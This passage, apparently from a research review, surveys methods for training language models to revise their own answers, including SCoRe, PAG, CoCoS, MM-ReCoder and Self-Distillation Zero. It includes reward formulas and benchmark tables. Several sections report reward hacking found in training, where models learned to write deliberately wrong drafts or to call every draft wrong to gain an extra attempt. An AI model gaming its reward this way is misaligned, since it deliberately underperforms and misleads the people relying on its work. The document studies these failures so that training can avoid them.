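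r₂ − β₂ · drift₁ − β₁ · (drift₁ + drift₂)

The researchers set β₂ to 0.1 for math and 0.25 for code, and β₁ to 0.01. These settings keep the draft close to what the original model would have written but leave the revision fairly free to change. The model can't gain much reward by improving its draft and copying it, so it has to produce better revisions.

Stage two starts from the resulting model and makes this larger:

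r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁) − β₁ · (drift₁ + drift₂)

The new term is a bonus for progress between the attempts, and α is 10. The bonus counts as part of the reward for the revision:

| Draft | Revision | Reward for draft | Bonus | Reward for revision, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

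If training applied the total reward to both attempts, a wrong draft followed by a right revision would earn the most, 11 compared with 2 for being right twice. The model could then learn to write wrong drafts even when it could write right ones. SCoRe avoids this by training each attempt only on its own reward, so a wrong draft never earns anything.

The large penalty for spoiling a right answer has no stronger effect on training than the reward for fixing a wrong one. The draft can't change by the time the model writes the revision, so the difference in reward between a right revision and a wrong one determines which revisions become more likely. After a right draft, a right revision earns 1 and a wrong one −10. After a wrong draft, they earn 11 and 0. The difference is 11 in both cases, so on average the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the reward for the revision by 11. This makes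 the second attempt count for far more than the first attempt or the drift penalties.

In some experiments, the researchers also had the model revise drafts from the original model during stage two. They report that this helped substantially when training data were limited.

### Where the gains came from

For math, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH training problems plus 4,500 of the original test problems, and tested it on the remaining 500. For code, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval.

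| Test and training | Draft | Revision | Share fixed | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, none | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing a loss that a user of the original model could have avoided by not asking for a revision.

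A more useful comparison is with the untrained model's drafts, which were 11.8 points less accurate than SCoRe's final answers. Better drafts account for 7.4 of those points and revising for the other 4.4.

The share of answers fixed understates what SCoRe learned, because better drafts left fewer mistakes to fix. The chance of fixing a wrong draft rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, and the chance of spoiling a right one fell from 30% to 2.3%. The trained model fixed 29 answers and broke 7, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one successful correction, the task was to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. The draft reached 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 and gave the remainder as 1. The revision replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, which left 24, and correctly gave 3. The researchers noticed that SCoRe was particularly good at correcting calculations and tended to write out more steps when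 it did.

The code results are the study's best evidence that training can make the revisions themselves better. Training raised the gain from revising by 9.1 points, and about 7.3 of those came from new fixes. The trained model's drafts solved two fewer problems than the untrained model's, so all of the improvement in the final answers came from revising. However, the researchers didn't report HumanEval results for reinforcement learning on single attempts, and a model trained that way might have reached a similar score on its first try.

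They also tested whether the models could repair wrong programs written by PaLM 2. SCoRe repaired 60.6% and Pair-SFT 59.8%, compared with 47.3% for the untrained model. But on HumanEval, Pair-SFT fixed fewer of its own drafts than the untrained model did. This fits the finding about distribution shift, although the PaLM 2 programs were written for MBPP problems, which resemble the training data more than HumanEval does.

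### Compared with a single attempt and with voting

For MATH, the study does include a model that trained with the same reinforcement learning on single attempts, along with versions of SCoRe that lack one of its parts:

| Training | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
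| SCoRe with STaR as stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% |

Training on single attempts gave the best drafts, at 61.8%. SCoRe's revised answers scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems, and took at least twice as much computation to produce. Single-attempt training would therefore have achieved 9.2 of SCoRe's 11.8-point improvement over the untrained model's drafts, without any revising. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so this comparison alone can't establish that SCoRe is better.

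Removing either stage one or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revising but didn't eliminate it. Either part alone seems enough to prevent complete collapse.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revising with voting, allowing 32 answers per problem. A vote among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points, though reading the drafts took some extra computation. The researchers don't report results for voting among answers from the model trained on single attempts, which would have been a stronger baseline.

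The model was trained with only two attempts per problem. When it kept revising for ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then leveled off.

### Does SCoRe work on other models?

Google DeepMind did not release its code, so other teams had to rebuild the method. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested their version on three open models. The table gives draft and final accuracy, averaged over 32 runs. The scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3 8B come from the same 500 MATH problems, and the scores for Qwen2.5-7B are averages over four math tests.

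| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| Single attempts | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Two attempts, ordinary reward | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

SCoRe's revised answers beat the first answers of the model trained on single attempts by 2.3, 2.8 and 2.7 points. These margins are close to the 2.6 points in the original study, which makes it much more believable that SCoRe has a small but real advantage.

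The case for SCoRe's two stages is weaker. Ordinary two-attempt training did just as well on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3 8B, and ended half a point lower on Qwen2.5-7B. Like the Google researchers, Jiang and colleagues found that the ordinarily trained model soon changed few of its answers. But the changes it still made were evidently good, so a model that rarely changes its answers may still have learned to correct them.

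Their own method, PAG, has the model judge its draft and write a revision only if it finds the draft wrong. The judgments earn separate rewards. When asked, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 14% of its wrong answers before training, 15% after SCoRe, and 76% after PAG. Here, too, each step has to train on its own reward. When the researchers let the reward for the revision count toward the judgment, the model learned to call every draft wrong, because that got it another try.

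Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, rebuilt SCoRe for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, using the same request to revise. SCoRe raised the average score of Qwen's first answers over nine tests from 53.3% to 55.3%, slightly above the 54.1% reached by training on single attempts. Gemma's average rose from 27.0% to 32.9%, below the 37.0% reached by training on single attempts.

They mainly wanted to know how the models would react to a counterargument. When a model's answer was right and another model argued for a wrong one, Qwen ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time before training and 49.1% after SCoRe. Gemma went from 25.1% to 28.9%. In SCoRe, the model is only told that there might be an error, and learning to keep a right answer after being told that apparently doesn't help against an actual argument. Models trained on objections they had written themselves kept the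 right answer about 89% of the time, but they also accepted far fewer correct objections.

Models that reason at length create a more practical problem, because the context for the second attempt has to hold the whole first attempt. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a comparison in which SCoRe got twice the usual length limit for this reason, but its revisions were still often cut off on the easier problems.

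### Small models that repeat themselves

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that SCoRe's first stage can fail completely. When they tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the draft kept drifting from the original model despite the penalty, and the reward fell to zero.

They suspected that the model's revisions were too similar to its drafts. Of its wrong revisions, 93% were nearly identical to the draft, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Stage one trains the model to keep the draft as it is and change the revision, and these goals conflict if the two are nearly the same. To test this, they fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on its own drafts paired with revisions by Gemini, so that its two attempts would differ. Stage one then ran without trouble, even with the penalty at 0.25. It also ran on the original Qwen with the penalty removed.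 Llama-3.2-1B collapsed in both cases, perhaps because it solved so few problems that it rarely received any reward.

Their remedy, CoCoS, drops the first stage and trains both attempts on one combined reward:

(r₂ − r₁) + γ · r₁

The researchers set γ to 0.5. With γ at 0, only the change between the attempts counted, and the model learned to write worse drafts. With γ at 1, only the revision counted, and the two attempts became nearly the same again.

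At that setting, a wrong draft with a right revision earns 1, while two right answers earn only 0.5, so whether training favors wrong drafts depends on how well the model revises. If it fixes a wrong draft with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b, a wrong draft earns f on average and a right one earns γ − b. After training, Qwen fixed 20% of its wrong drafts and spoiled 4% of its right ones, so a wrong draft earned 0.20 on average and a right one 0.46. If a model could fix more than about half of its wrong drafts, training would again favor them.

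CoCoS also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests that a program passes, so that a small model gets credit for partial progress. Qwen's revised programs solved 54.2% of MBPP with this reward and 51.2% with the all-or-nothing one.

| Model, on MBPP | Draft before training | Draft after | Revision after | Share fixed | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.8% | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
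| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6% | 57.2% | 59.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 46.4% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 13.0% | 0.8% |

The figures before training are for the original models with three worked examples in the prompt. Cho and colleagues ran CoCoS on fine-tuned copies of those models. The copies got no examples and scored between 9% and 17%, so comparing against them makes the improvement look much larger than it is.

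With the same method, Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder improved almost entirely by revising, while Llama improved almost entirely in its first answers. On HumanEval, which none of them had trained on, revising added 2.4 to 5.5 points. Some of the corrections were quite simple. In one, the draft contained a working function under the wrong name, although the tests in the prompt used the right one, and the revision just renamed it. The study includes no model trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes such training would have prevented.

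### Two-stage training for charts

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the two-stage idea to a task where the model sees a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. After the first attempt, a program runs the code and shows the model the resulting picture or the error message, so the model revises using outside information.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 160,000 charts paired with their code. This training improved the model's code, but when asked to continue, the model repeated its first program more than 80% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on 7,000 revision dialogues generated by a much larger model, keeping only those in which the chart had clearly improved. The repetition stopped, but revising still made the charts slightly worse on average.

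Reinforcement learning then proceeds in two stages. In stage one, the model writes one draft and eight revisions of it, and training compares the revisions. Because all eight start from the same draft, differences in their scores come only from the revisions. This serves the same purpose as SCoRe's drift penalty without having to keep the model's drafts from changing. In stage two, the model writes eight separate drafts and revises each one, and the revision's score is used to train both attempts.

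The table compares this training method with others. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the text, colors, layout and chart type match the original. The last three columns give percentages of charts.

| Training | Draft | Revision | Improved | Got worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempts from the start | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 46.9 |
| Both attempts, with a bonus for improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
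| Revisions only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Revisions only, then both attempts | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 21.6 |

Because the bonus counted toward the draft as well as the revision, the model learned to write very bad drafts, a problem that SCoRe's separate rewards are meant to prevent. The share of drafts that ran fell to 64.5%, from 91.8% without the bonus. Training with the bonus produced worse final charts than two-stage training, although it would be by far the best method if judged only by how many charts improved. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing the same behavior in their own experiments.

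Tang and colleagues attribute the repeated code to the start of training, when changing a working program made it worse on average, so the model learned to leave it alone. Gemini's collapse might have a similar explanation.

For the final model, they added a reward from a larger model that judges how similar the charts look. They also trained a version on single attempts for comparison. The visual score in the last column comes from GPT-4o.

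| Model | Programs that ran | Match score | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt training, one attempt | 95.0% | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| Two-stage training, one attempt | 92.5% | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| Two-stage training, two attempts | 96.5% | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Two-stage training, four attempts | 97.5% | 86.5 | 84.9 |

Revising added 1.3 points to the match score, but much of that came from programs that crashed on the first attempt and ran on the second. On charts that appeared in both attempts, the average gain was 0.3 points, with 7.3% of charts improving and 4.5% getting worse. GPT-4o, without this training, gained 0.85 points on such charts.

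With two attempts, the final model beat the model trained on single attempts by 0.5 points on the match score and 1.0 on the visual score. The researchers didn't give the single-attempt model a second try with the error message, which might have let it fix many of its own crashes.

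## 2025 to 2026: Whether training teaches correction or only the habit of revising

SCoRe and its successors train a model to revise when instructed to, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 revise without being told. They reason at length before answering, and partway through they often write something like "Wait" and check a step or try another approach.

Self-revision can emerge from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its reasoning and answer as one output, and the reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is right. When the model corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer, training makes the whole output more likely, including the words that began the correction. But successful outputs also contain checks that changed nothing, and training reinforces those too. Smaller models often pick up the same style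 through fine-tuning on a larger model's written reasoning.

A reasoning trace doesn't mark where the draft ends and the revision begins, as a revision dialogue does. The model may also abandon an approach before stating any answer, leaving no draft to compare with the final answer. SelFee also wrote its draft, feedback and revision as one continuous text, but it followed the fixed format of the dialogues it imitated.

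### Revising more often and revising better

A model that revises often isn't necessarily good at it. To separate the two, let r be the chance that the model revises an answer, s the chance that revising a wrong answer makes it right, and t the chance that revising a right answer makes it wrong. With a as the accuracy of the first answers, and assuming the model revises right and wrong answers equally often,

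gain from revising = r · [(1 − a)·s − a·t]

Training that only creates a habit of revising raises r, the share of answers the model revises. If r doubles and nothing else changes, any gain or loss in accuracy also doubles. Suppose revising corrects 30% of the wrong answers it is applied to (s = 0.3) and spoils 10% of the right ones (t = 0.1). A model with 60% accuracy then gains 1.2 points if it revises a fifth of its answers and 2.4 points if it revises two fifths. A model with 80% accuracy loses 0.4 and 0.8 points at the same rates. In behavior collapse, r instead falls close to zero.

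Training that teaches correction raises s or lowers t. A model can also learn to revise wrong answers more often than right ones, which improves its decisions about when to revise.

### The same mistake in two places

A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may be unable to correct it, or may be able to but never start. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by showing models the same mistake either in their own unfinished reply, which they then continued, or in the user's message. Neither prompt asked the model to check anything.

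In one example, the model was asked what 1 + 1 makes, and the question was followed by "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn when this sentence was in its own reply, but when the sentence was in the user's message, it objected and gave the answer as 2.

The tests use three sets of mistakes. The first consists of wrong answers to trivial questions. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each worked solution to a GSM8K problem. The third, from the PRM800K dataset, contains real mistakes in solutions written by language models. The table shows how often, on average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer.

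| Test | Mistake in the model's reply | Mistake in the user's message | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the mistake in its reply / accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means it makes no difference where the mistake appears, and 100% means the model never recovers from a mistake in its own reply. The average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let users insert text into their replies, scored 41.4%.

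Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the average blind spot by 89.3% and brought some ordinary models level with their reasoning versions. With the added word, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 91.8% over the three tests, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1. On these tests, reasoning training seems to have contributed little beyond getting the model to start correcting itself.

However, the experimenter added "Wait" only where there was a mistake, which amounts to outside information. The tests also contain no correct solutions, so they don't measure how often a model would change a right answer to a wrong one, and a model that objected to everything could score well.

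Another experiment supports the idea that the position of the mistake itself matters. Tsui calculated the average difference between the two conditions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads). Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations toward the user condition at the last token of the mistake raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

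### Training on traces that contain corrections

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used for fine-tuning. In five common collections of ordinary answers, the typical example contains none of the words that often begin a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". The typical example contains 30 of these words in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 traces containing errors and their corrections, which cut the blind spot by 76.0%. The tests were mostly mathematical, but more than 98% of the sampled traces were not, so the model can hardly have learned much math from the traces. In a control experiment, Tsui changed the error-correction content of the traces and concluded that this content accounts for a large share of the reduction, so extra training in general can't explain all of it.

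The underlying accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K are more informative than the percentage:

| | Mistake in the model's reply | Mistake in the user's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.9% | 65.2% | 97% |
| After fine-tuning | 36.3% | 55.6% | 35% |

The model recovered from far more mistakes in its own reply, which is a real improvement, but it corrected fewer of the user's mistakes than before. That drop also makes the blind spot smaller, because accuracy on the user's mistakes is the denominator. Had that accuracy stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44%. If training had improved correction in general, the model should have corrected more of the user's mistakes. It seems more likely that the model learned to start correcting, and that its ability to correct is at best unchanged.

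More extensive training may do more to teach correction. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 37.1% of mistakes in its own reply and 69.4% of those in the user's message. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces recovered from 69.4% and 90.5%, respectively. But the training may have raised both rates by making the model better at logic puzzles rather than better at correction.

### Mistakes the models made themselves

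Most of these results concern mistakes that someone else put into the model's reply. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as the user's mistakes. Across several tests, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, corrected 89.5% of the inserted GSM8K mistakes when they appeared in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own mistakes from another math collection. Part of the difference comes from harder problems in that collection. Without the two hardest sets, the model corrected 12.5% of its own mistakes. The rest is probably because a model's own mistakes are concentrated in problems it finds hard, while mistakes inserted into random problems are often in ones it could have solved.

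Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the mistakes a model knows enough to catch, since it may fail to react to others it could have corrected. That is reasonable, but it means the 64.5% blind spot is a poor guide to how many real mistakes better training would fix. Removing the blind spot completely might fix only about one in ten of these small models' mistakes.

Training on inserted mistakes has the same problem. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes an attempt to teach correction without reinforcement learning. The researchers inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning, excluded those errors from the loss, and trained models to recognize and correct them. Accuracy did not improve significantly, even on simple artificial tasks. Some models learned to catch their own error but then often made the same one again. Correction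 was much weaker on the models' own errors than on the artificial ones, even when the artificial errors covered the same kinds of error well.

### What reflection changes in a reasoning trace

If reasoning models were good at correcting themselves, their outputs should often contain a wrong answer followed by a right one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems, with 3,427 outputs per model. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and a program checked whether each answer was right. In a sample of 100 outputs, people agreed with 94% of the marked answers.

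The researchers call the text between one stated answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections either kept the previous answer or replaced a right answer with another right one. Usually, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure may understate how well the models correct themselves, because strong models usually get the first answer right and then have nothing to correct. The gain in accuracy is a better measure, but it also misses corrections made before the first answer. If a model notices a wrong step and fixes it before stating an answer, the study counts the first answer as right. In a revision dialogue, such a correction would likewise be part of the draft.

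The late reflections have some value. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and accuracy on the 2025 edition of a hard math competition fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the detector's mistakes. The model also wrote 29.9% fewer tokens.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On easy problems, they stated an answer early and spent much of the remaining output confirming it. A model that chose well when to revise would reflect more where its answer was more likely to be wrong.

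This fits *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which compared self-correction methods and found that adding them to reasoning models brought limited improvement and took a lot of time.

### Training with more reflection, and with more corrections

Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from reflection. They took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, cut each trace at six different points, from the first stated answer to the sixth, and had the original model finish each version. This produced six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer problems. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

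They also compared two existing reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how many percentage points of each accuracy gain came from the first stated answer and how many came from the reflections after it.

| Comparison | Gain in first answers | Gain from later reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at the sixth answer instead of the first | 3.75 | 0.3 |
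| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion parameters | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | 4.6 | 0.3 |

Almost all the improvement was in the first answer. Models fine-tuned on the longest traces wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem than those fine-tuned on the shortest, for a gain of 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that reflections in training data help because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

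Another experiment varied the kind of reflection. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace in which Qwen3-8B turned a wrong answer into a right one and another in which it only confirmed right answers. They built five training sets containing between 0% and 100% of the corrective kind. When a model stated a wrong answer, the chance that its next answer was right was as follows:

| Share of corrective traces in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
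|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Examples of successful correction were no more useful than examples of checking an answer that was already right. Final accuracy hardly varied either.

This result can be reconciled with Tsui's finding that the error-correction content matters if traces teach a model to recheck its work, and rechecking helps only with mistakes the model can already fix. Even the traces without corrections of a stated answer showed a model returning to its answer repeatedly, so every version taught rechecking. The two studies also measured different things, since Tsui's model had to continue from an inserted mistake, often in a problem it could have solved, while the models in *First Try Matters* had to correct answers they had reached themselves.

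### Reinforcement learning without the ability to reason

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) tested this dependence on existing ability using Korean, in which many models reason less well than in English. The study first measured how often models could correct a student's wrong solution when instructed to. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 67.8% of the time in English and 34.7% in Korean, while Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 73.4% and 39.3% of the time. Giving the instruction in English while leaving the problem in Korean helped only a little, so understanding the request was not the main difficulty.

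The researchers then trained three models with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and the correct format. To test correction, they chose 100 problems that the model had failed from each of two Korean math sets, and showed the trained model each problem with its wrong solution.

In the other version, they fine-tuned the models before the reinforcement learning. The training examples were self-correcting solutions that began in English, continued in a mixture of the two languages and ended in Korean. The researchers trained only 100 neurons, small units of the network, which they had identified as important for processing Korean. These are the shares of wrong solutions that the models corrected:

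| Model and test | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 29% | 68% |

Reinforcement learning alone produced little correction, except with Qwen3-8B on MATH. That model had already been trained to reason, so the exception fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds on an existing ability. Reinforcement learning also raised overall accuracy more after the fine-tuning (2.7 to 8.7 points) than without it (0.2 to 3.4 points).

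Kim and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning made the models' existing English reasoning available in Korean. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the fine-tuning examples also demonstrated self-correction, so the models may simply have learned that format. But one comparison supports their conclusion. When they trained Llama on the same examples with a standard method that adds a small set of new parameters, its score for correcting students' solutions barely moved, from 34.7% to 35.1%. Training the Korean neurons instead raised it to 43.2%, so the examples alone were evidently not enough.

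The 4% for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to the model already being able to solve most GSM8K problems without correction, but the test used only problems it had failed to solve.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, revision training teaches correction. If so, a trained model should be more likely to succeed each time it revises a wrong answer, whoever made the mistake, and it shouldn't change more right answers to wrong ones. It should also learn more from examples of real corrections than from examples that confirm an answer.

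On the other reading, training mainly teaches the habit of revising. If so, the model should revise more often, but each revision should be no more likely to succeed. A small amount of data from almost any subject should be enough to teach the habit, and inserting the word "Wait" at the right point in the model's output should work nearly as well as training. The benefit should be large where the model had been leaving mistakes it could fix, and small where it can't fix them.

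Most of the evidence on fine-tuning with traces fits the view that training teaches only the habit of revising. Tsui's non-mathematical traces worked on math, but the model got no better at correcting the user's mistakes. Corrective traces had no advantage in *First Try Matters*. In another fine-tuning experiment, from February 2026, models retried more often, but each retry was no more likely to succeed.

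Even a habit of revising can be useful. Llama's result on inserted mistakes rose from 1.9% to 36.3% because it began using an ability it already had. But none of these studies has shown that models with this habit keep their right answers, which matters most when a model is already accurate.

Some evidence also suggests that training teaches correction. *Confidence v.s. Critique* reports that prompts which improve a model's ability to keep right answers tend to weaken its ability to fix wrong ones, and vice versa, as one would expect if prompts only changed how readily the model revises. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data improved both abilities, which a change in how often the model revises can't do alone. On code, a model trained with SCoRe also fixed more wrong answers and broke fewer right ones in response to the same request. SCoRe rewards the revision separately, whereas ordinary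 reasoning training lets the model earn its reward on the first try.

The best-supported view is therefore that imitating traces teaches a model when to recheck its answer, and that better correction requires either a more capable model or training that rewards the model for correcting its own mistakes. If revision data mainly improves the first answer, developers can train for that directly, as they do with Self-Distillation Zero, a 2026 method.

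## 2026: Using revisions to improve the first answer

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to give revised answers on its first try, and RISE later had a version in which the model being trained supplied its own better answers. Several methods from 2026 combine the two ideas by having the model improve its own recent answers during training and learn from the improvements to answer better the first time.

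Practice at revising doesn't do this reliably. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied feedback that is available in training but not when someone uses the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning over several attempts, with feedback in between, improved the second attempt but hardly changed the first. So they trained the model to write the revision directly from the question. Training makes this quantity larger on average:

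(r_revision − average r of the drafts) · log p(revision | question)

The reward r is again 1 or 0. If one of four drafts is correct, their average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this from each revision's reward gives a correct revision a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one a weight of −0.25. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would make every weight zero whenever all the revisions are correct, which is when the feedback has worked best. Fine-tuning only on correct revisions is a special case in which incorrect ones get a weight of zero, and Song and colleagues found that it worked less well.

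### Self-Distillation Zero: learning to revise

In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher by seeing information that the learner doesn't get. This is usually a worked solution. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, needed only a program that marks final answers. Their method begins with a revision phase:

1. The model answers 10,000 questions once each and gets about half of them right.
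2. After a right answer, the researchers add the phrase "Let me rephrase the above solution." After a wrong one, they add "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over."
3. With the question, draft and phrase in view, the model writes three new versions of each answer.
4. The researchers keep 6,000 records in which the new version is right.

They then fine-tune the model on the sum of two losses:

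revision loss = −log p(revision | question, draft, phrase)

generation loss = −log p(draft, phrase, revision | question)

The generation loss, which the researchers describe as preserving the model's ability to answer from scratch, trains the model on the whole record, including any wrong draft. The model therefore also learns to write a bad answer, declare it wrong and start again. The trained model does this, and its answers become much longer. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 3,708 tokens to 8,458.

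At this point, much of the improvement may come from revising within a single output. Training with both losses raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over eight tests from 49.8% to 57.6%. The generation loss alone raised it to 56.4%, and the revision loss alone to only 52.2%. However, the revision loss did more to help the model fix a draft when told that the draft was wrong.

### How one mark becomes guidance for every token

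The distillation phase moves this ability into the first answer. A frozen copy of the model from the revision phase becomes the teacher, and the learner starts as an identical copy. The learner answers 9,000 new questions, once each, and a program marks the answers. The teacher reads the question, the learner's whole answer and the phrase that indicates whether it was right. It then goes through the same answer again and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. It doesn't write a revision. Training makes this sum smaller:

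Σₜ Σᵥ p_learner(v) · log [p_learner(v) / p_teacher(v)]

The outer sum runs over the positions in the answer, and the inner sum runs over every possible next token v. The learner's probabilities depend on the question and the answer so far, while the teacher's also depend on the complete answer and its mark. The sum is zero if the learner's and teacher's probabilities match at every position.

Suppose the learner answers the earlier question about twelve pens at £2 for three with "12 × £2 = £24". At the first token, it gave a probability of 90% to "12" and 10% to "4". The teacher's input includes the whole calculation and the fact that the result is wrong, so it gives 20% to "12" and 80% to "4". This position adds about 1.15 to the loss. At the multiplication sign, the two models' probabilities nearly match, so that position adds almost nothing. These invented probabilities show how a mark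 for the whole answer can lead to a correction at one token.

The mark doesn't show where the mistake is, so the teacher has to locate it, which is why the revision phase matters. When the researchers skipped this phase and used the untrained model as the teacher, average accuracy rose only from 49.8% to 51.4%.

In 200 answers, the disagreement between teacher and learner was concentrated in a small fraction of the tokens when the answer was wrong and spread more evenly when it was right. In one wrong solution, the two disagreed at a faulty argument from symmetry. This is encouraging, but one example can't show how often the teacher finds the real mistake.

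Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, give more evidence that precise corrections help. They compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favors those with above-average rewards. When the teacher was given step-by-step criticism of the learner's answer, the learner did 16.11 points better than with GRPO, and 5.27 points better than when the teacher was given a reference solution. A reference solution differs from the learner's in wording and approach throughout, so it pushes the learner to change even the steps that were right.

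### What Self-Distillation Zero gained

He and colleagues tested two models on six sets of math problems and two sets of programming problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy when they were not separately asked to revise their answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| Self-distillation with worked solutions | 51.2% | 43.4% |
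| GRPO | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Self-Distillation Zero, revision phase only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Self-Distillation Zero, both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

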